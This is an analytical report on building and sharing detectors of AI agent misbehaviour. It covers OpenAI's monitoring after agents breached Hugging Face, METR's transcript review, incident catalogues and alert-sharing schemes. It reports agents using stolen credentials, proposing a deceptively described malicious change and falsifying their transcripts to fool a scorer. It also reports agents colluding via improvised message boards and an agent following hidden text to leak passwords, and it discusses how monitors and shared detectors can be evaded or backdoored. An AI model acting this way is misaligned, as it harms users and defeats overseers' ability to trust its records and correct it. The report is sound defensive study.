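Before the incident, OpenAI used monitors that read agents' written reasoning mainly on internal coding work and less on research. After the incident, it extended them to training and evaluation runs of its most advanced models. The monitors check the reasoning, tool calls and sequences of actions for signs of cheating, sabotage, data theft and attempts to get around safeguards.

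OpenAI also changed how it responds to alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, on-call staff knew what the agents were doing but let the run continue. Under the new rule, they would have been expected to pause it unless they could conclusively show that the alarm was false.

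This rule makes false alarms more disruptive. METR says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations. A false positive rate of 0.1% across 30,000 agents would produce about 30 false alarms, and any of them could stop an experiment if staff couldn't resolve it in time. OpenAI may be able to tolerate such interruptions, but a company whose agents serve customers might not.

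OpenAI is also making changes that don't depend on reading text. It is adding sensors to the machines that run the agents, and tripwires, which are decoys that an agent doing legitimate work would have no reason to touch. A tripwire should cause few false alarms, but it catches only agents that come across it. OpenAI is also building tools to stop all evaluations of a given type quickly, and to end a run automatically if nobody answers an alert.

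OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI also tested a model that reviews risky tool calls before they run. In preliminary experiments, this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session tested.

Both claims are plausible, because the agents often wrote plainly about what they were doing. One agent reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." But OpenAI made the claims about a case it already knew, and it doesn't report the number of sessions or a false alarm rate. METR's investigation didn't cover the safeguards, so it isn't an independent check on either claim. Even if the first claim is right, an alert a day or so before the breach would have come later than the one on 27 June. The new rule about pausing may therefore matter more than the better detector.

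### Turning the transcripts into labels

METR's investigation also shows how much work it takes to label a large incident. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, so they relied on AI agents to do most of the reading. This used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript.

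The AI agents reviewing the transcripts made mistakes that a careful person probably wouldn't have made. One missed a large part of the data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one session, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent description. The first reviewing agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. A classifier trained on labels from reviews like these could learn the same bias.

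Estimates also depended on definitions. One classifier found that at least 20% of the agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. Another found 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which an agent had falsified the record, but it missed some known cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

That 7% is a problem for any detector that assumes the trajectory is accurate. The altered entries METR found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool an automated scorer, not people. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR found altered outputs in the transcripts it received. They may be describing different runs or logs. Either way, a company should record tool calls separately from the agent's own reports, somewhere the agent can't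 change them.

Most of the transcripts were also missing a little activity. METR estimates that it had slightly more than 90% of what the agents did on the message board. This is good coverage for reconstructing events, but an automatic label of "no misconduct" might be wrong if the missing part contained misconduct.

These 1,300 transcripts provide many useful examples, but they all come from one incident. Agents copied each other's methods and answered each other's messages, so a team that trains a detector on the transcripts should test it on a different incident.

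### METR's list of graded incidents

A team that wants to train a classifier on several incidents could draw on METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which held 44 by June 2026. In each, an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention. METR excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so these cases are closer to natural misconduct than most of the experimental data.

METR grades each incident on two scales. Overreach measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and deception measures what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from agents that stayed within their task to agents that resisted an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down. A language model then ranks the incidents within each tier.

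These grades could be more useful for a detector than a label of good or bad. For example, a team could check whether the detector's misses are concentrated among the most deceptive cases. But with only 44 incidents, some tiers will contain very few examples, and the collection alone is far too small to train a classifier.

The incidents come from three sources:

| Source | Incidents |
| --- | --- |
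| METR's own evaluations | 18 |
| Public documents, mostly about real use | 24 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with its models) and three come from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may account for more cases only because it describes individual incidents in enough detail to grade, so the count doesn't show that its models misbehave more often. A classifier trained on these cases could easily learn to associate Anthropic's models with misconduct.

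METR's own 18 cases aren't a random sample either. METR had found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and picked the ones that seemed most interesting in a quick review. That suits a list meant to illustrate risks, but the list can't show which kinds of misconduct are most common.

Twenty-five of the incidents involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. But an agent that erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear on the list, and METR says it can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

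### Incidents in posts on X

Users see many sessions that developers never describe in public, and some of them post screenshots. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, used such posts on X, formerly Twitter, to look for incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. They worked in four stages:

1. They searched for posts that mentioned AI, contained an image or a link to a shared chat, and used words related to scheming or words of shock or surprise. This gave 3,391,950 posts.
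2. A cheap language model removed the posts that seemed irrelevant, with instructions to keep anything borderline. It kept 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post and its images and scored the evidence on a scale up to 9. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more.
4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

A post only had to pass the cheap model's check to be counted among the 183,420 that the paper calls transcripts. The 698 incidents are "scheming-related", a broader category than scheming. An agent that openly ignores an instruction can qualify.

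Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the lowest score that met the cut-off. A score of 5 means that scheming-related behaviour is more plausible than a mundane explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there are doubts about credibility. A cut-off of 6 would have left 182 incidents.

The highest score was an 8. An agent had proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a blog post shaming him. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which weren't explicitly designed to cause this.

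To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by hand. The researchers measured agreement with a quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of posts that one rater scored i and the other scored j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated. A disagreement of three points counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one point. The measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement between the two experts was 0.70, and agreement between Claude Opus 4.6 and the experts' consensus was 0.77.

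The model therefore seems to apply the scale about as well as a person. But the researchers chose it because it did best of nine models on those same 52 posts, so the 0.77 is probably a little high. The sample also can't measure a low false positive rate. If the model wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to 0.2% of the 183,420 posts, it would produce about 370 false reports, or two-fifths of the 895.

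Fake screenshots and exaggerated stories are another risk. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told the model to give lower scores to jokes, promotional posts and cases that could be ordinary errors, but they accept that some reports may still not be authentic. They compare the method to the British scheme through which patients report side effects of medicines, where individual reports are uncertain but many together can reveal a pattern.

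Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first screen rose by a factor of 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general by 1.3, so growth in complaints about AI doesn't fully explain the increase. It could still reflect more people using agents, or using them for longer tasks, because nobody knows how many sessions the posts are drawn from.

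A more basic problem with training a detector on the posts is that a screenshot usually shows only part of a session, without all the tool calls or the earlier steps. The posts are more useful for finding types of behaviour that a team hasn't thought of. The team can then look for the same behaviour in its own logs, or ask the person who posted the screenshot for the full session.

### What an incident record should contain

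A full trajectory shows what the agent did, but often not why it did it. Ezell and colleagues trace incidents to three kinds of cause, which can combine in a single chain. In the case of the document agent that followed hidden text and leaked passwords, they might be these:

| Kind of cause | In this incident | What the record needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System: how developers trained and built the agent | The agent's software didn't filter out hidden instructions | The model version, its standing instructions and a description of the software around it |
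| Context: the task, tools and information | A document contained the hidden text, and the agent could open every repository | The document, the available tools and the permissions at the time |
| Cognitive error: a failure to understand or decide correctly | The agent treated the text as a request from its user | The prompts, the written reasoning and the actions, in order |

A classifier trained on logs that contain only the leak may learn to flag password files. If the logs also contain the document, it could learn to detect the hidden text before the agent has opened anything.

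Some causes of anomalous behaviour don't appear in any single session. In April 2025, an update made one of OpenAI's models flatter its users excessively. OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. An investigator would need training documentation, and perhaps access to the model, to test that explanation.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists further questions that METR thinks an investigation should answer, including which safeguards were active, whether the agent tried to deceive people and whether copies of the model colluded. The first question matters for training data because an agent may behave differently when a safeguard blocks its first attempt.

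The record should also give the time of each action. OpenAI couldn't supply these timestamps to METR in time, so the investigators had to estimate them from other evidence. Without timestamps, it's hard to tell whether an alert came early enough to prevent harm, or which of two agents produced an idea first.

To train or test a detector, a team also needs to know which steps were bad, which alerts fired, how people responded to those alerts and how somebody first discovered the incident. It needs ordinary sessions by the same agent from the same period for comparison. Near misses are worth recording in the same format, since they will probably outnumber incidents that caused harm.

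### Incidents that nobody noticed

Even perfect records would cover only the incidents that somebody noticed and chose to record or report. Suppose that agents cause 200 incidents in a year. In half of them an agent deletes files, which people usually notice, and in the other half it quietly copies data. The numbers are invented:

| | Deleted files | Copied data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents that happened | 100 | 100 |
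| Incidents that somebody noticed | 80 | 5 |
| Incidents that reached the collection | 40 | 1 |
| Share that a detector would flag | 95% | 10% |

The detector's expected true positive rate is about 93% on the 41 incidents in the collection, but about 53% on all 200. Adding more incidents from the same sources wouldn't help, because they would have the same bias. A classifier trained on the collection would also have 40 examples of deletion to learn from but only one of copying.

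Companies' incentives can add to this bias. A developer may publish an incident that it caught early and keep quiet about one that its monitor missed. METR says it was aware, while working on its report, that it might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators. Confidential channels for sharing incident reports could reduce this problem, but they wouldn't include incidents that no company has noticed.

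Searching old logs again after each discovery is a partial remedy. OpenAI did this after the Hugging Face incident, reviewing millions of past sessions from training and evaluation. It found that agents had already learned to use improvised message boards during training, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had increased over one of the training runs. Such a search can find many earlier examples after a single known incident, but it mostly finds behaviour that resembles that incident.

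If a team records how people discovered each incident, it can also train its detector on incidents that a monitor caught and test it on those that users reported. If the detector does much worse on the user-reported incidents, its score on the monitor-caught ones is a poor guide to what it will miss.

The overlap between the two groups also gives a rough estimate of how many incidents remain unknown. Suppose users report 20 incidents, a monitor finds 30, and 10 incidents are in both groups. The monitor found half of the incidents that users reported. If the two sources are independent, it probably found about half of all incidents, so the total is about 60. Together they found 40, which leaves about 20 unknown. The true number is likely to be higher, because the incidents that users overlook are often hard for a monitor to detect too.

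## Sharing data, detectors and alerts among partners

Another company may already have noticed the kind of incident that a team's own users and monitors overlook. Many companies run agents on the same few models, so a fault that one of them finds may well occur at others. Pooled incidents would also test a detector better. If a detector catches all 25 of one company's incidents, its miss rate is probably below 11%. If twelve companies contributed 25 incidents each and the detector caught all 300, that bound would fall to 1%. This assumes that the incidents are independent, which is doubtful if the same model failed in the same way at all twelve companies. The bound would also apply only to the pool as a whole, so the detector could do much worse at any one company.

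Companies don't have to hand over full records to benefit from each other's experience. They have roughly four options:

| What the company shares | What the partner gains | What the company discloses | Does it work on the partner's agents? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw trajectories | Data for training, relabelling and replay | Prompts, code, customer data and its own failures | Uncertain, because a classifier may learn the first company's tools and style |
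| Labels and descriptions of behaviour | Something to look for in its own logs | That the problem occurred, and what its monitors look for | Often, if the description doesn't depend on particular tools |
| A trained detector | A classifier without the training data | Possibly some training data, and a way to practise evasion | Usually only with a new threshold |
| Alerts | A warning | The type of problem, its severity and its timing | Only if the partner can connect the alert to its own sessions |

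### Raw trajectories

A partner that receives a full trajectory can do almost anything with it that the original company can. Suppose a company shares the trajectory of a session in which its agent followed hidden text in a document and leaked passwords. A partner could give the same document to its own agent to see how it responds, or add the trajectory to its training data.

The session also contains the team's documents, repository names and passwords. Software can remove the most sensitive parts, as Snowflake's does with access keys and user identities before its detector reads a trajectory. But heavy redaction can remove the evidence too, and Zavrak's classifiers did much worse without the text of the tool calls. One compromise is to replace each value with the same label wherever it appears. If an outside email address becomes "outside address 1", a classifier can still learn that the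 agent sent a file outside the company, but not that the address belonged to a competitor, which may be why the session was bad.

Partners can check whether trajectories are useful across companies by adapting Keevers's hold-out test to leave out one company at a time instead of one kind of work. A company considering joining should look closely at the worst result, since its own agents may be as unusual as those of the company left out in that test.

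Trajectories from tests are easier to share than records of real incidents because the customers in them can be fictional. After a real incident, a company can invite a few outside investigators in rather than send the records out, as OpenAI did when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach. This limits disclosure, but other companies then get a report instead of records they could use to train a classifier.

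### Joint training without pooled records

In federated learning, several companies train one model while their trajectories stay on their own computers:

1. A coordinator sends every company the same starting model.
2. Each company trains the model for a while on its own trajectories.
3. Each company sends back the model's new weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.
4. The coordinator averages the weights and sends out the result for another round.

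The average usually counts companies in proportion to their data:

w = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k, summed over the companies k

Here w_k is the value that company k returns for a weight, n_k is its number of trajectories and n is the total number. If three companies with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 trajectories return 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, the new value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44.

The returned weights can still reveal something about the trajectories. An attacker can sometimes reconstruct training examples from the weights, especially if a company trained on only a few examples.

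Secure multi-party computation can hide each company's contribution. Suppose companies A, B and C want to know how many of their sessions, in total, connected to a suspicious address. The counts are 4, 0 and 9, and no company wants to reveal its own. Each company splits its count into three random-looking pieces that give the count when it adds them up and keeps only the last two digits. It keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others:

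| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C | Last two digits of the sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's count | 61 | 80 | 63 | 04 |
| B's count | 17 | 45 | 38 | 00 |
| C's count | 72 | 11 | 26 | 09 |
| Last two digits of the column's sum | 50 | 36 | 27 | 13 |

The companies publish only the bottom row. Its numbers, 50, 36 and 27, add up to 113, and dropping the hundred gives the total, 13. Company A can work out that the other two had 9 between them, but not how many each had.

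The same method can average the weights in federated learning, so that the coordinator never sees any one company's weights. Additions like these are fast, but multiplications require the companies to exchange more messages, so running a whole neural network this way is much slower.

Such methods could be useful for problems spread thinly across many companies. If a faulty update causes one strange session at each of fifty companies, a joint count would show a pattern that no company could see alone. A joint count only works if the companies can tell that they are counting the same thing.

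Bogdanov (2023) suggests in *On Collaborative Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Operations Between Allies* that allied countries could uncover globally coordinated cyberattacks through joint anomaly detection on service logs. The concept paper, published by the Estonian company Cybernetica, also proposes a network for exchanging machine-readable warnings about attacks. It contains no experiment, so it isn't evidence that a joint detector would catch more than separate ones.

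According to the report, each partner needs compatible computing infrastructure under its own control, but Bogdanov found that none of the large cloud providers offered a scalable way to do secure computation across different clouds. The allies would also need a standard message format and rules for classifying each other's data.

An anomaly detector trained jointly on every partner's normal sessions may treat anything that is normal for one partner as normal for all. If one partner's agents routinely scan networks, the detector may stop flagging a scan by another partner's document agent. To avoid this, each partner could use the jointly trained model only to turn sessions into vectors, then learn from its own records which vectors are normal.

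### Labels and descriptions of behaviour

A company can share a useful warning in one sentence, such as "the agent failed to open a file and later claimed to have read it". A partner can add that sentence to a language-model monitor's prompt or search its own old logs for similar cases. Many of the best detectors in the experiments were prompted language models, so a good description may be nearly as useful as a trained detector.

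The description reveals almost nothing about customers, but it shows that the company had the problem, and an attacker who obtains it learns what the monitors look for.

A shared description of anomalous behaviour can be too specific or too vague for a partner to use. A list of tool names may fit only one company's agents, while "the agent exceeded its authority" leaves the partner to decide what that means. A better description covers the act, the evidence for it in the log and an innocent case that looks similar. For network scanning, it might include the condition that the target wasn't on the list of systems the user had permission to test. A partner can then apply that condition using its own list.

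Partners may use the same label for different things. One company may use "overreach" for any unrequested action, and another only for actions that break a permission rule. A classifier trained on both sets of labels would learn a muddle of the two definitions. The companies could find such differences with little effort by each labelling the same hundred test sessions before they pool any data.

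### Trained detectors and local recalibration

A company can share a detector by giving its partner a copy or by letting the partner send sessions to a detector on the company's servers. A copy keeps the partner's sessions private, but anyone who gets hold of it can try variations of an attack until one passes. Keeping the detector on its own servers lets the company limit such attempts, but the partner has to disclose its sessions.

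OpenAI chose to keep control of a classifier for images of child sexual abuse, which it announced in November 2026 in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Vetted organisations can use it free of charge through OpenAI's programming interface, according to Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. In early internal evaluations, the classifier found about as many abusive images as the existing system and cut the number of images that needed review by 48%. Flagged images were therefore about twice as likely to contain abuse, since finding the same number of abusive images among 52% as many flagged images raises precision by a factor of 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9.

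These figures come from OpenAI's own tests, so a partner would need to check whether they hold for its images. A detector of agent behaviour probably needs even more local testing, because legitimate work varies so much between companies. A probe won't work on a partner's agents if they run on a different model. A detector that reads text can run on any agent's trajectories, but its threshold may be wrong for the partner's agents.

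Suppose company A shares a detector with a threshold that gives a false positive rate of 0.5% on its own agents. Company B's agents also do security testing, and on them the same threshold gives a rate of 5%. (Both rates are invented.) On 18,000 acceptable trajectories, about as many as Snowflake's agents produce in a day, false alarms would rise from 90 to 900. If each takes ten minutes to review, the daily review time would rise from 15 hours to 150.

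Company B can correct this through local recalibration, which means setting the threshold from its own records:

1. It collects about 2,000 recent sessions that reflect its usual mix of work.
2. It runs the detector on them and ranks the scores.
3. It reads the highest-scoring sessions and removes any that are bad. Suppose 1,999 acceptable ones are left.
4. It sets the threshold at the tenth-highest remaining score.

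A new acceptable session from the same mix of work then has a 0.5% chance (10 in 2,000) of scoring above the threshold. In general, if the threshold is the k-th highest of n scores, the chance is k / (n + 1). The expected number of false alarms falls back to 90 a day, without company B disclosing anything to company A.

The third step prevents bad sessions from raising the threshold. If 30 bad sessions stayed in the collection and had the highest scores, the threshold would be the tenth-highest of their scores. The detector would then catch only about a third of similar sessions.

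Even with careful recalibration, raising the threshold to reduce false positives makes the detector miss more bad sessions. Suppose the old threshold caught 82% of bad sessions at company B. If the scores of good and bad sessions follow bell curves of equal width, raising the threshold enough to cut false positives from 5% to 0.5% would reduce the share of bad sessions caught to about 50%.

Company B can limit the loss by using a separate threshold for security tests. Suppose tests make up 10% of its sessions and the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. Then about 81 of the 900 false alarms come from the 16,200 ordinary sessions, and the other 819 come from the 1,800 tests. If company B raises the threshold only for tests, the detector stays as sensitive as before on the other 90% of sessions. The company must record which sessions are tests somewhere that agents can't change, or an agent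 could get the more lenient threshold by claiming to run a test.

Recalibration can't fix a detector that doesn't reliably rank company B's anomalous sessions above its normal ones. To test the ranking, company B needs examples of both, and it may have to stage the anomalous ones.

### OpenAI's alerts without content

Companies that won't share their detectors or records may still agree to share alerts. Some of OpenAI's business customers have zero data retention, which means OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. OpenAI's safety checks for these customers used to judge each interaction separately. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, August 2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions.

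The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each conversation could be ordinary research, but together they may be preparation for an attack. OpenAI also gives the example of an agent that carries on after being told to stop, so Private Safety Processing is meant to cover misbehaviour by agents as well as misuse by people.

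It works like this:

1. The customer keeps its prompts and responses in storage that it controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.
2. Automated systems examine related interactions together.
3. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
4. OpenAI decides whether to take action against the activity.
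5. The customer investigates in its own records. It can choose to send OpenAI some of the content, for instance to appeal.

OpenAI learns little from a single alert, because eight categories and four levels of severity, say, would allow only 32 possible alerts. A series of alerts could reveal more. For example, a burst of severe cyber alerts from a bank might show that the bank is testing its own defences.

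OpenAI's staff don't see the content, so they can't check for themselves whether an alert was right. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* says that OpenAI gave few details on how it will handle false positives. OpenAI can't work out what share of its alerts are correct from appeals alone, since customers may ignore some false alarms and have no reason to write in about correct ones.

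Customers could instead return a verdict of "real" or "false alarm" on every alert, which would disclose very little. If they marked 700 of 1,000 alerts as false alarms, OpenAI would know that the precision was about 30%, provided the verdicts were honest. A customer misusing the model would have reason to lie, but a customer whose agent had exceeded its task would usually want the problem fixed. OpenAI still couldn't train a new classifier on the alerts, because they don't contain the behaviour itself.

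The promise that OpenAI's staff can't read the content is also weaker than it may sound. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, written before OpenAI's technical paper was due, points out that the company's own software still has to unlock and read the data. It also criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for not publishing an independent audit or their criteria for unsafe behaviour. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), considers the design entirely feasible but hard to verify. Gogia adds that no system can detect behaviour over time without storing some information about it.

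Remote attestation could help a customer verify which monitoring software is running. The processor runs the software in an isolated area of the hardware and signs the software's digital fingerprint. The customer compares this fingerprint with that of a version an auditor has examined, and releases the decryption key only if they match. The customer still depends on the auditor to establish what the software does.

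Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the summary of a talk by an OpenAI engineer, includes remote attestation among the technologies that could make access to data auditable. It lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Updates are especially difficult for a detector because it needs them often to keep up with new models, and each one changes the software's fingerprint, so the auditor has to examine the software again. In November 2026, OpenAI began a closed test of a related service, Private Inference, which processes customers' requests in isolated hardware.

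OpenAI had promised a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing for September, the month the rollout began. By November, its developer documentation cited an appendix to the white paper, so the paper has evidently appeared in some form.

The same documentation shows that customers don't always keep control of their content. With advance written notice, OpenAI can make some models unavailable to a customer under zero data retention. It may then store that customer's content in encrypted logs on its own systems, without human review unless the law requires it. If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can impose stricter terms that let its staff read flagged content. It also keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review, whatever the customer's settings.

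### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring businesses that used Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their conversations for 30 days. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes a risk report in which Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular but called it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. Many businesses declined to use the model.

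Anthropic then worked with more than 100 customers on a compromise, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a moving window of recent traffic and send any flags directly to the customer. No Anthropic employee has to review the flags. By the time OpenAI began testing Private Inference, Anthropic had opened a beta version of its safeguards to business customers.

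The safeguards look for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and the use of stolen credentials. Anthropic mentions misbehaviour by agents as one reason for monitoring, but most of its examples of what the system looks for are misuse by people. A company worried about agents overselling their work would probably need another detector.

Anthropic's customers also have to handle the alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Many wanted to do this. Strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material or reports on drug safety, and a bank or hospital may already have staff with the right clearance. A small company without a security team may leave the alerts unread.

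This division of work also creates problems for Anthropic, which has little evidence for improving the detector unless customers tell it which flags were correct. And if a customer is misusing the model, the flag goes to the organisation that should be investigated. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what the company learns from a flag, or what it does if a customer takes no action.

### OpenAI's alerts in Snowflake's detector

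Snowflake, which helped design Private Safety Processing, plans to feed OpenAI's signals into its own detector as additional context. This makes sense because Snowflake knows things that OpenAI may not, such as the user's role and which systems they are allowed to test.

As with any two-stage detector, the gain from combining partners' alerts depends on how much their mistakes overlap. Suppose 1 in 10,000 sessions is bad, and OpenAI's system flags half of the bad sessions and 0.1% of the acceptable ones. About 5% of its alerts would then be correct. Suppose Snowflake's detector flags 80% of bad sessions and 0.2% of acceptable ones. If both flag a session and their mistakes are independent, the session has about a 95% chance of being bad.

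But both systems may wrongly flag the same legitimate work, such as security tests. If Snowflake's detector flagged 30% of the acceptable sessions that OpenAI's system had flagged, the chance would be only 12%. Snowflake's information about permissions should help avoid this. Snowflake has announced the plan but no results, so it's too early to say how well it works.

A customer may also be the only party that can see a whole session. If an agent uses an OpenAI model to plan and an Anthropic model to write code, each developer may see too little to recognise a problem. The customer can run a detector that combines the developers' alerts with the full trajectory. This detector shouldn't treat the absence of an alert from either developer as evidence that the session was harmless.

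### What existing sharing arrangements cover

Companies and governments already have several channels for sharing information about AI risks, but most of them focus on attacks and dangerous capabilities:

| Arrangement | What members share | Does it cover agents' own misbehaviour? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | Possibly, if members treat it as a vulnerability or a capability |
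| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Anonymised reports of AI incidents | It could, but the focus is on attacks against AI systems |
| Proposed US information-sharing centre | Warnings about AI security threats | This isn't its stated purpose |
| Allied test-and-evaluation agreements | Test facilities, methods and staff | Only if the allies decide to test agents |

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities. Its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of them develop leading models, so they are the companies best placed to compare how agents fail. But the agreement doesn't commit them to sharing labelled trajectories, and outsiders can't see how much they exchange.

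MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, launched its incident-sharing scheme in October 2024. The scheme grew out of ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, so it suits incidents such as hidden text hijacking the document agent. A company might not think to report that the agent skipped two files and claimed to have read them, because no attacker was involved.

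The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, that would pass threat information between operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and banks. Banks already have groups of this kind. One that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks advised Anthropic on its safeguards. Such a group could compare its members' alerts without involving AI developers.

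Military allies share test facilities. *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) lists US test-and-evaluation agreements with eleven countries, and a separate programme with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The partners can use each other's facilities for a fee and post staff there. These agreements predate today's AI agents and don't set up an exchange of incident records.

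They could still be useful for testing detectors. Stanley-Lockman explains that tests of deep-learning systems are valid only for the setting where they took place, and that testing in an ally's unfamiliar environment can show whether a system is reliable. An ally could run a detector on its own agents at its own site, then report the false positive rate and the share of planted bad sessions it caught. Neither country would have to send the other any trajectories.

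### Objections to sharing

Any copy of a trajectory can leak, and a court can demand it. In a 2025 copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never kept their data. Sharing only alerts therefore gives real protection, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has addressed whether a lawsuit against it could reach logs on a customer's servers.

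Partners that are rivals could break competition law if they used a safety group to exchange prices or coordinate releases, and sharing raw trajectories might reveal unreleased products. But the US competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law. By the same reasoning, a technical description of how an agent got around a restriction should be fairly safe to share. It would be much riskier for rivals to jointly delay a model because of that description.

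Companies may also worry that an alert proves they knew about a danger. A company that receives 200 shared warnings and reads 50 could look worse in court than one that never joined the sharing group. Legal protection for companies that share in good faith would reduce this fear. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offered some protection, but Congress gave it an expiry date. Congress also wrote it for threats to computer systems, so it wouldn't obviously cover an agent that misleads its own user. Staying out of the group doesn't remove the risk, because the company's own logs may already show what its agents did.

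When partners train a detector together, one may contribute bad data, by accident or on purpose. Suppose five companies propose changes of 0.10, 0.12, 0.11, 0.09 and −2.0 to one of the detector's weights. The average is −0.316, so the last company has reversed the direction of the change. That company has little effect on the median, which is 0.10. However, it might be honest and the only partner with records of a rare kind of incident, and using the median would then discard information that the others lacked.

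Secure computation makes harmful contributions harder to manage because it hides what each partner contributed. The partners can require each contribution to stay within certain limits, and each can test the new detector on its own sessions before using it. Such a test would catch a detector that had become worse in general, but probably not a backdoor that makes the detector ignore any session containing a particular phrase, since none of the test sessions would contain that phrase. Companies are safer sharing descriptions of behaviour, which people can read and reject.

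If every partner uses the same detector, misbehaviour that it misses at one company will probably be missed at the others too. Separate detectors are less likely to miss the same things, although this advantage shrinks if they use the same language models. A small company with no detector is still better off with a shared one. Companies that can afford their own could keep them different and share alerts and descriptions of what they catch, so that when one company detects something new, the others can look for it too.
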